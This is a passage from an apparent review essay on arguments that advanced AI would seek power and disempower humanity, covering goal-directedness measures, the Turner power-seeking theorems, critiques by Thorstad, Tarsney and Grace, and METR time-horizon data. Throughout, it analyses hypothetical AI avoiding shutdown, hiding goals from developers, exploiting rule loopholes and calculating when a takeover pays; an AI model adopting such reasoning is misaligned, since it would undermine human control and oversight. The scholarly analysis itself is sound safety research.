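|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19 for the cheese, because the measure counts systematic avoidance and pursuit as equally goal-directed.

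If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can score many candidate goals and take the highest score. They still have to choose what the goals may be about. If goals can be about the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is Shah's triviality objection again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But if researchers leave out what the system really steers towards, the score can be misleadingly low.

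An experiment in a small grid world supports the link between hard tasks and wanting. It enlarged the area that counted as the goal and measured policies that were optimal for each version. As the task got easier, the policies' score for pursuing the whole goal area fell, because more policies would have done well without aiming at it. Their score for reaching the nearest goal squares stayed high, because they always headed there. Success at a difficult task is better evidence that a system is steering towards something than success at an easy one, though its target may be narrower than the task description suggests.

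### Which outcomes, and how far ahead

Neither method measures how far a system's wants extend beyond the situations in which somebody has tested it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score describes behaviour in the situations the system meets, and can change when those situations change. They also prove that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. So a system that steers towards an outcome next week, and can affect it only through an outcome tomorrow, must also steer towards tomorrow's outcome. An argument for disempowerment needs the opposite inference, from short-term goals to long-term ones, which doesn't follow from this proof.

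It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour which outcome it wants, because behaviour depends on beliefs too. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A cures everyone with a hidden condition and nobody else, while treatment B cures 40% of all patients. An agent that wants only cures and knows these facts will switch from B to A once the chance that a patient has the condition rises above 40%. If an agent that wants only cures switches at 60% instead, one can infer that it overestimates B. But an agent that has accurate beliefs and dislikes giving treatment A could also switch at 60%.

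Levine notes that one can't recover both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions. An agent that always stops when told to might want to obey, or it might want to finish its task but believe that resistance would fail. Soares's definition doesn't distinguish between these agents as long as they behave the same way, but only the second has a reason to resist once it believes it can succeed.

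## What the mathematical results on power-seeking require of an agent

Even when an agent's behaviour doesn't show what it wants, one can count how many of its possible goals would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Several researchers have proved theorems that do this. These theorems make precise Bostrom's claim that some means are useful for almost any goal. The best-known ones cover only agents that act optimally, while later ones cover many other agents but need new assumptions.

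### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. As in Cotra's scenario, a discount rate, $\gamma$, can make later rewards count for less, and an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is optimal if no other policy brings more expected discounted reward.

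An agent with an optimal policy therefore maximizes expected utility, where utility is a sum of rewards for the states it passes through. The model leaves out agents that care how they reached a state, such as one that values keeping its promises, unless the states include that history.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

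$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and the reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for $s$, because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

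Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets 1/2 on average, and this average is its power. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. If it can choose among five states to stay in, the average is 5/6. An agent has more power in this sense when it has more options, and switching it off removes those options.

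### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Suppose an agent must choose between going left and going right, and the two actions lead to separate parts of its environment. Suppose also that everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, once we relabel some of the states. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is then optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, they count them in groups. Each group contains all the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states, and the result holds within every group.

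This theorem holds for any discount rate, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it. A related theorem needs less symmetry and covers agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward, which depends on where they could end up.

A hypothetical robot will end up permanently either switched off or working in one of four rooms. The rewards 10, 7, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to these five states in 120 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in 24 of them. A patient, optimal robot therefore accepts shutdown in only one assignment in five. With 99 rooms, it would accept shutdown in only one in a hundred. In the same way, Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions make it best for the player in Pac-Man to escape a nearby ghost, because dying leads to a single end state and staying alive leads to thousands.

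Whether the robot avoids shutdown depends on how much it values future rewards. Suppose shutdown is one step away and gives a reward of 6 at every step from then on, while the best room is two steps away, through a corridor with no reward, and gives 10 at every step. With a discount rate of 0.5, shutdown is worth 6 and the room 5, so the robot lets itself be switched off. With a rate of 0.9, shutdown is worth 54 and the room 81, so the robot goes to the room.

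It isn't true by definition that optimal agents tend to seek power. The paper describes a small environment in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the route to the higher-power state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also warn that trained policies are rarely optimal and that real agents seldom observe everything relevant. They conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

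### Replacing optimality with a changeable target

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their agent needs only a decision rule with a setting that can change, such as a utility function. They call the rule retargetable from shutdown to other outcomes if, whenever a setting makes it favour shutdown, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour the others. If each such setting has $n$ rearrangements of this kind, with no overlaps, the rule favours the other outcomes under at least $n$ times as many settings as it favours shutdown.

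In the example with five end states, whenever an assignment of rewards leads the robot to choose shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any room makes the robot go to that room instead. There are four rooms, so $n$ is 4, and the robot avoids shutdown for 96 assignments and accepts it for 24.

The robot doesn't have to pick the best state for this to work. The table applies several decision rules to the same 120 assignments.

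| Decision rule | When the robot chooses shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: picks the highest reward | Always, in the 24 assignments where shutdown has the 10 | 20% |
| Minimizer: picks the lowest reward | Always, in the 24 where shutdown has the 0 | 20% |
| Satisficer: picks at random among rewards of at least 5 | A third of the time, in the 72 where shutdown has at least 5 | 20% |
| Quantilizer: picks at random among the best two | Half the time, in the 48 where shutdown is one of them | 20% |
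| Random: ignores the rewards and picks any state | A fifth of the time, in all 120 | 20% |
| Stubborn: ignores the rewards and picks shutdown | Always, in all 120 | 100% |

Every rule except the stubborn one distinguishes the five states only by their rewards, so each state gets a fifth of the choices. The 20% reflects the number of options and doesn't show that the robot has a desire to survive. A robot that chooses at random avoids shutdown just as often as a maximizer.

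Maximizers and satisficers also differ in a way that matters for safety but doesn't show in the average. A maximizer whose goal favours one of the rooms never accepts shutdown, while a satisficer accepts shutdown a third of the time whenever shutdown is good enough. So a robot that settles for a good-enough plan might still happen to choose one that involves disabling its off switch, but it has no reason to insist on that plan.

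Turner and Tadepalli still assume that the agent can bring about the outcome it selects. They distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination, and even their random agent does the second. Bringing about a selected outcome is close to wanting in Soares's behavioural sense, except that the outcome can be arbitrary.

The results also require the agent's target to concern outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by going down. If rewards depend on what the player eventually achieves, most ways of assigning them favour going down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. But if rewards depend only on the first action itself, most ways of assigning them favour one of the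 four fatal actions, so the player will usually die. Shah's twitching robot has a target of this second kind, since it concerns only the robot's movements. Turner and Tadepalli consider such targets less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to machine learning by treating the training process as the decision rule and the reward function as its setting. In their video game example, an older training method called DQN never produces a player that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards, so developers can't use rewards to direct the player to anything outside. If a method that explores better produces a player that stays in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and a sword outside will produce a player that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier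 to retarget, and that at some level of capability they will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward functions.

That prediction requires a connection between the reward and what the trained agent pursues. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits the prediction to policies that optimize the reward function they were trained on. Turner has also argued that capable training methods don't necessarily produce such policies, since reward changes a network's behaviour but need not become the network's aim.

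### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to make the result more applicable to trained systems by considering the goals an agent might learn. They assume that the agent learns an internally represented goal, much as Ngo and colleagues define one, and that it is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training.

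The agent then faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown. The key step in the proof is to change the agent's goal so that it avoids shutdown, while leaving every reward in the training data the same. The same training data therefore fits both agents that would accept shutdown and many that would avoid it, and the counting argument applies to the goals consistent with that data.

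If training doesn't constrain how the robot values its five end states, shutdown is best under one in five of the goals compatible with that training, as before. But suppose developers have interrupted the robot so often, and in such varied circumstances, that shutdown is best under every compatible goal whenever somebody asks for it. The robot would then accept shutdown under all of them. How far the result applies to a real system depends on how much its training has narrowed the possible goals.

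Krakovna and Kramar's result also depends on treating the compatible goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here. If networks tend to learn "stop when told to" from many examples of stopping, it hardly matters that many other goals fit the same examples. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses these theorems in its argument about human override, concedes that the result replaces one idealization, optimality, with another, training-compatibility.

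### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The system can move between these states but can never leave the network.

If Dreamland has ten states and there are still four rooms, the robot can end up in fourteen places. The best of these is in Dreamland for ten out of every fourteen assignments, or about 71%. The robot kept working for 80% of assignments when there was a single shutdown state. With Dreamland, it keeps working for only 29%, even though a robot that stays in Dreamland forever is no more useful than one that is switched off.

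If the theorems describe how real agents behave, developers could make agents safer by adding harmless states. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but it implies that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does. The original count then has the same weakness, because a robot that wants coffee delivered might not care which of the four rooms it works in. It would then be choosing between two options, shutdown and coffee, rather than five.

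A defender could reply that a real system that stays on can reach a huge variety of outcomes, and that its goals are more likely to concern differences between those outcomes than differences between ways of counting sheep. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI systems will care about, and the counting argument was supposed to support a prediction without such a claim.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from facts about rearranged goals. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He might value helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping comes out best in only a quarter of the possible rearrangements of these numbers. It doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and moral learning, not from a random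 draw. Adding more crimes to the list would shrink the fraction without making him any more likely to have become one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others, but they add that ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Thorstad goes further and expects that a superintelligent system, even with imperfect moral learning, would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This reply assumes that the system would also act on that conclusion. Cotra's argument about training gives reasons to doubt that it would, and the theorems don't help decide between Thorstad's argument and Cotra's.

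Even if an agent's desires were random, the resulting biases might not be dangerous. Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found only biases towards certain choices, including those that leave more options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. A bias towards having options is also different from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. And since power here means the ability to achieve one's goals, an agent could seek it for a good purpose, such as saving the whales.

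### When power is worth pursuing

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea in a more general setting than reinforcement learning. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that leads to one of at least three outcomes. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome, can produce any utility function, and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

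Tarsney defines an agent's power as the lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He compares positions in several ways, and the strength of the result depends on the comparison used.

| What makes position A more powerful than position B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| A also lets the agent improve a little on anything B offers, whatever the agent wants | Almost certainly chooses A |
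| A does this only if we swap some outcomes for others | Is more likely to choose A than B |

Survival is usually an example of the first comparison, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and get the same result as if somebody had destroyed it. Free information is similar, since the agent can always ignore it.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his first results are fairly elementary, but he points out that they also imply a willingness to take some risk for power. If A is better than B whatever the agent wants, any maximizer will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of getting A instead of B.

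Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons are often inconclusive. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

- An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 can expect 1 from A and 5/6 from B.
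- An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 can expect 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B.

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which position an agent with unknown goals will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

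The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most maximizers would find this tempting unless they already expected to do well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. If near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the status quo is worth 0.6, the agent should try to gain power when its chance of success is above about 63%. If the status quo is worth 0.9, it needs a chance of about 95%. Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may not help much in predicting what agents will do in a world where many have comparable strength and even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power.

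More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when seeking power requires disempowering others.

### Agents that do not maximize

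Tarsney's proofs assume a maximizer, so the case for power-seeking by other agents rests mainly on retargetability. Satisficers and quantilizers can avoid shutdown under most settings without maximizing anything. The exception is the stubborn robot, which always switches itself off, and it may seem unimportant because nobody would build one.

But a useful robot could work in whichever room its goal favours and still shut down whenever a person tells it to. Developers could redirect it from any room to any other, so it would be as versatile as the maximizer. Once told to shut down, though, it would do so under all 120 assignments, so no change to its goal would make it resist. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful systems to be retargetable because people want to use them for many tasks. That gives developers a reason to make systems that can switch between tasks, but not to make their response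 to a shutdown order depend on the task.

The robot with a rule against touching its off switch is similar, and so is a system averse to seeking power. In a brief discussion of such aversions, Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. But developers do know something about an agent's preferences, and they can train for the aversion. The theorems don't establish whether it would survive in a situation unlike any in training, because that depends on how trained systems generalize.

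## From some power-seeking to the loss of human control

A robot could evade one shutdown order without humans losing control of their future. The classical argument could move quickly from such an incident to human disempowerment, because a maximizer with an unlimited goal takes more power whenever that helps. Systems that merely plan, or have learned some goal, might stop seeking power much earlier, so the newer arguments need another reason to expect that humans would lose control.

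Thorstad's three claims about instrumental convergence divide the gap into stages, each harder to establish than the one before. Goal Realization, the claim that power is useful, is mostly about how the world works, so one can see that money would help Thorstad without knowing how he makes decisions. Goal Pursuit is a claim about behavior, that many agents would seek power. Predicting that Thorstad wants his monthly salary but wouldn't rob a bank requires knowing what else he values, and how much.

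Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. It requires more than showing that they would seek some power, since even a person who robs a bank may not want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people don't try to rule the world partly because they would fail, but also because they don't want to.

Thorstad also notes that many authors, including Bales and colleagues in their review, define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. That makes the thesis easy to defend, but the argument then needs other premises to show that AI is dangerous.

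### How misaligned an agent would have to be

The premise that usually fills the gap is misalignment. In what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He objects that the two halves need different kinds of misalignment. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world for that reason. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough:

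- Catastrophic underweighting: the agent thinks some kinds of human disempowerment are much less bad than it should.
- Rapid swamping: the agent values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowerment.

Suppose the correct value of disempowering humanity is −1,000,000 points, and an AI that manages tea plantations would gain tea worth 1,000 points by doing it. If the AI overvalues tea by a tenth, it would count the gain as 1,100 points and still not take over. If it counts disempowerment as only −10, it would take over because of underweighting. If it values disempowerment correctly but gets a point for every plantation and has room for two million of them, it would take over because of swamping.

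Thorstad doubts that the known causes of misalignment will produce errors this large. Russell imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which then gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks this could happen if developers had to write the goal as a simple formula, but language models already understand instructions much better than that. He asked GPT-4o whether it would use this method, and it answered that it would not, because the purpose of a cure is to save lives. He adds that many examples of learned goals going wrong involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut down whole forests elsewhere.

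GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means. Cotra's fictional model Alex would give the same answer whatever its goals were. Thorstad's point about the size of the errors is harder to answer, because showing that training produces errors doesn't show that they are catastrophic.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point with pictures of faces. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component out of human values could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, the best future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but networks that generate faces hardly ever leave it out. A person writing down human values from memory might omit boredom, much as a child drawing a face from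 memory might omit the nose. A commenter on her essay objects that values are harder to learn than faces because people can't observe them directly, only behaviour that may be mistaken or accidental. Checking a face is also easier than checking how a system would behave with power over everyone.

### Wanting without limit

A maximizer like Bostrom's paperclip maker never has enough, but other agents may find that taking over isn't worth the trouble. Grace says that she would like some good romance, and that controlling the universe would help if she could have it without any effort. But taking it over would be extremely hard and require vast resources, so the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. It would be easier for a powerful AI, and she thinks the argument has to show that it would be easier by enough to make it worthwhile.

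Suppose an agent can get at most 100 points. It expects 90 if it carries on as normal, 99 if it takes over successfully, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 91%. If its goal instead has no upper limit and a successful takeover is worth 1,000,000 points, a chance of one in ten thousand is enough. An AI with limited wants might therefore still disempower humans for a small gain if it was almost certain to succeed, but that gain would have to outweigh anything else it cared about.

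Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no real system could have the kind of utility function the classical argument describes. The number of possible outcomes grows explosively with the number of things that affect each other, so no physical computer could evaluate them all. He concludes that this rules out convergence on goals such as power. He also argues that language models take their goals from users' prompts and, unlike living things, have no drive of their own to survive or dominate.

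Grace agrees that true maximization is too hard to compute. She calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and includes humans among them, but she thinks humans are "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". People don't have to evaluate every possible future to notice that money is useful, and an AI wouldn't have to either. Heylighen's argument rules out a perfect maximizer, but not an ambitious planner that uses rough estimates. His point about prompts is more relevant to the danger, though it depends on whether further training gives models goals that don't come from the user.

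### Many goals and many agents

Having several goals doesn't make an agent safe. Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing banks because they include fairness and the welfare of others. An AI's other goals might be fast servers and tidy code, which would give it more reasons to acquire computers. So the argument for catastrophe can drop the maximizer's single goal, but it must still assume that any concern the agent has for people, or for the limits they set, is too weak to stop it.

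The conclusion doesn't require a single agent either. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so the number of capable AIs could grow quickly, and that they might seize a great deal of power if they cooperated. They call this "supernumerosity". Whether copies would cooperate depends on what they want. A thousand copies of a coding agent may compete for the same servers if each wants its own program to pass its tests. But if they all want the same lasting change in the world, any copy's success is a success for the others. Many copies can therefore take the place of one very powerful agent in the argument only if their goals overlap in this way.

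Grace tests the whole argument by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, seek power, and don't share all of humanity's values. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human control. One could reply that corporations consist of people, or aren't smart or coherent enough to do so. But Grace says the argument about AI must then mention these features and show that AI systems are different.

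In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a discussion of her essay, a reader argues that a large corporation can hardly keep a massive conspiracy secret, whereas AI has no such problem coordinating with itself. The reader adds that AI could be much faster than people and easy to replicate. This is a real difference, but being alike could also make copies safer. If training has made one copy likely to report a conspiracy, it has probably made the others likely to report it too.

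### Rules and their loopholes

An agent that follows a rule against taking control won't take it, however much it would gain. Disempowerment therefore requires agents that have no such rule, or whose rule has loopholes.

Small loopholes matter more when an agent searches harder. Suppose a rule blocks 999 of every 1,000 possible ways of gaining control. An agent that considers five of them at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding one that the rule permits, while an agent that considers 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Intense search can have much the same effect as ignoring the rule, which is why Ngo and colleagues worried about an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty. But this assumes that the agent will use any loophole it finds. An agent that cares about the rule's purpose will reject many plans that the wording allows.

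People may also give AI systems power, in which case the systems don't have to break a rule to get it. Bales and colleagues give the example of armies that let AI control their drones. A rule against seizing power might not cover what an agent should do when people ask for power back. But even with control of the drones, an agent would still need a reason to keep them or use them against people.

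### Lasting long enough

Disempowerment is permanent by definition, but an AI could cause it without wanting to keep power forever. If an AI that cared only about the coming year killed everyone during that year, the loss would still be permanent. A short-term goal mainly makes disempowerment less likely by weakening the motive for it. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so she thinks there may be limited economic reason to train AI systems to have very long-term goals.

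A commenter on her essay replies that a more powerful AI would get much more done in the same period. An agent with a one-month goal has no use for a takeover that would take ten years, but it might have a use for one that would take two days. Speed can therefore partly make up for a short horizon.

A series of successors might also keep power longer than any one system could. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib that AI systems may not want to improve themselves, because they might not be able to control the goals of the improved versions. This makes an AI less likely to start such a series deliberately. But people may keep training new systems in similar ways, and those systems could end up with similar goals without any plan to preserve them.

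### Whether buyers would want a maximizer

Carlsmith and Ngo both expect people to build agents because agents are useful. Grace replies that the kind of goal-directedness people will pay for may not be the kind that leads a system to seek control of everything. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely but don't look for new ways to bring it about or try to become more consistent in pursuing it.

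One of her examples is a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might do the job reliably without ever considering a plan outside those rules. Towards the other end of the scale, she imagines an advanced thermostat that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many systems could fall between these two, and she sees no clear reason for the market to favour those closer to the thermostat.

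If maximizers are dangerous whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to avoid them. Buyers who can't specify exactly what they want would run into smaller versions of the problem long before a catastrophe. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. She still expects buyers to choose systems with more agency than is best for society, because other people will bear some of the harm. The made-up numbers below show how this could happen.

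| Assistant | Value of its work | Harm to the buyer | Harm to others | Net value to the buyer | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ambitious | 15 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Relentless | 18 | 9 | 20 | 9 | −11 |

The buyer chooses the ambitious assistant, although the cautious one would be better for everyone taken together. Nobody chooses the relentless one.

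Grace argued in 2021 that agents come under pressure to become more coherent, which could turn a weak pseudo-agent into a stronger one. In the 2022 essay she adds that an agent's attempts to correct itself may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and starts valuing them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such failures are less common than successful corrections, but she isn't sure.

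A commenter on the essay makes the obvious reply, that competition will favour more goal-directed systems, and argues that an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. This seems right where success is easy to measure and the winner takes business from everyone else. The argument applies less well to a hospital or a law firm, which can lose more from one unpredictable act than it gains from slightly better results.

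A more serious problem with Grace's argument is that buyers can avoid only the harms they know about. If a system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, as in Cotra's story, the relentless assistant will look as safe to buyers as the cautious one and do better work. The argument is strongest for failures that show up in ordinary use.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that even if a slightly superhuman AI does best by working within human society, a single system will eventually be able to take over. This is plausible if everything else stays the same, but people may also get better at controlling AI, partly with help from other AI systems, so the capability needed for a takeover could keep rising.

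In one of the futures Grace described in 2022, people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output. That future now looks less likely because companies have put so much effort into agents. But her main argument allows for agents if they aren't relentless. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

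### The affirmative case in philosophy

Philosophers who set out the case for concern assume different amounts of agency. Bales and colleagues assume only that AI systems will have some kind of goals and be able to pursue them. They ask why such systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why people would deploy them anyway. The systems would need great skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power, but not consciousness or a single general intelligence. Developers might deploy them because competition leaves little time for safety, or because some people don't take the danger seriously, just as some are unconcerned by climate change. Bales and colleagues treat even the assumption about goals as open to question, and they conclude that it is unsettled whether advanced AI is likely to seek power.

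Richard Ngo and Adam Bales defend the argument in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, with more emphasis on machine learning. According to Thorstad, they call goals misaligned if people would find them undesirable. They argue that goals that lead to good performance in training may not do so in new situations, and that developers may fail to detect bad goals because advanced systems are hard to interpret and may have reasons to deceive them. Their premise about agency is therefore that a system has goals that guide it in new situations, and that it can hide them. This helps explain how a misaligned system could get past its developers, but not why it would go as far as disempowering humanity, since an AI with a minor misaligned goal, such as promoting green tea, could also have a reason to hide it.

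Leonard Dung defends the strongest conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed. The conclusion follows from these five premises, so it is at least as probable as all five being true. Someone who gives each of the first four a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, and treats the last as certain gets about 66%. Lowering the fourth to 30% gives about 22%.

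The last premise is almost true by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. The fourth premise depends on a strong assumption about agency. Dung expects a misaligned AI to try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can succeed and that success would be useful and do little harm to its own final goals. This follows if the AI optimizes for those goals, as the classical maximizer does.

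Dung considers the objection that an AI's mind might be as messy as a human's, with many competing drives. Some people dislike being the centre of attention, and that alone would stop them from ever trying to rule the world. He replies that a messy AI's goals would be very hard to predict, and that only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. He also thinks reinforcement learning may produce strict optimizers, because the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal. But counting possible goals has the same weakness here as in the theorems, and a system trained this way needn't adopt reward as its goal. Without the assumption of strict optimization, Dung's fourth premise needs much more support.

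In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire a lot of power, and asks whether humans would then lose control. He argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. Thorstad adds that, in many of the senses Bales distinguishes, disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For instance, people might lose influence over many decisions but still be able to regain it.

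### What each premise supports

The table below assumes that the systems are highly capable and their goals are misaligned to some degree. Disempowerment also requires any attempt at it to succeed. The row for Dung is for comparison, since he assumes something close to the classical maximizer.

| Premise about agency | Strongest conclusion it supports unaided | Extra premise needed for disempowerment |
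|---|---|---|
| Goals of some kind (Bales and colleagues) | Some systems may have a reason to seek power | Their actual goals make total control worth seeking |
| High scores on most of six traits (Ngo) | Many systems will plan for large or distant outcomes, and some will seek power to achieve them | Nothing else they care about outweighs the gain from taking control |
| Planning with strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | Some systems will seek power in some circumstances | Their objectives last long enough, and taking control is better by their own standards than any alternative |
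| Internally represented goals (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) | Some systems will competently pursue the wrong outcome in new situations | The goals are broad in scope, and no other goal restrains them |
| Whatever ordinary training produces (Cotra) | Systems will exploit their supervisors' mistakes | They want lasting outcomes that human control limits, and people don't notice in time |
| Wanting defined by behaviour (Soares) | Systems will get around obstacles in their tasks, sometimes including people | They also treat their own operators as obstacles |
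| Choices that developers can redirect to other outcomes (Turner and Tadepalli) | Systems will avoid shutdown under most settings | Training leaves their goals close to a random draw, and avoiding shutdown requires disempowering people |
| Weak pseudo-agency (Grace) | Systems will do harm where their habits don't fit the situation | People hand over so much control that they cannot recover it |
| Optimization of misaligned final goals (Dung) | Systems will try to disempower humanity once they expect to succeed at low cost | No further premise about agency |

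## What experiments and incidents show about current systems

Researchers can now test whether some premises about agency are true of real systems, because companies have built agents that work for hours on their own. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

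The recent figures are rough. A correction in March 2026 lowered some of them by up to 20%, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs.

Task length is still good evidence of planning in Carlsmith's sense. If an agent spends hours repairing a program, people can predict that it will look for the cause of an error before it changes the code. Task length is weaker evidence about what an agent cares about, because somebody else chose the task.

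### How fully models use their abilities

An agent that badly wants a result should use every ability it has to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

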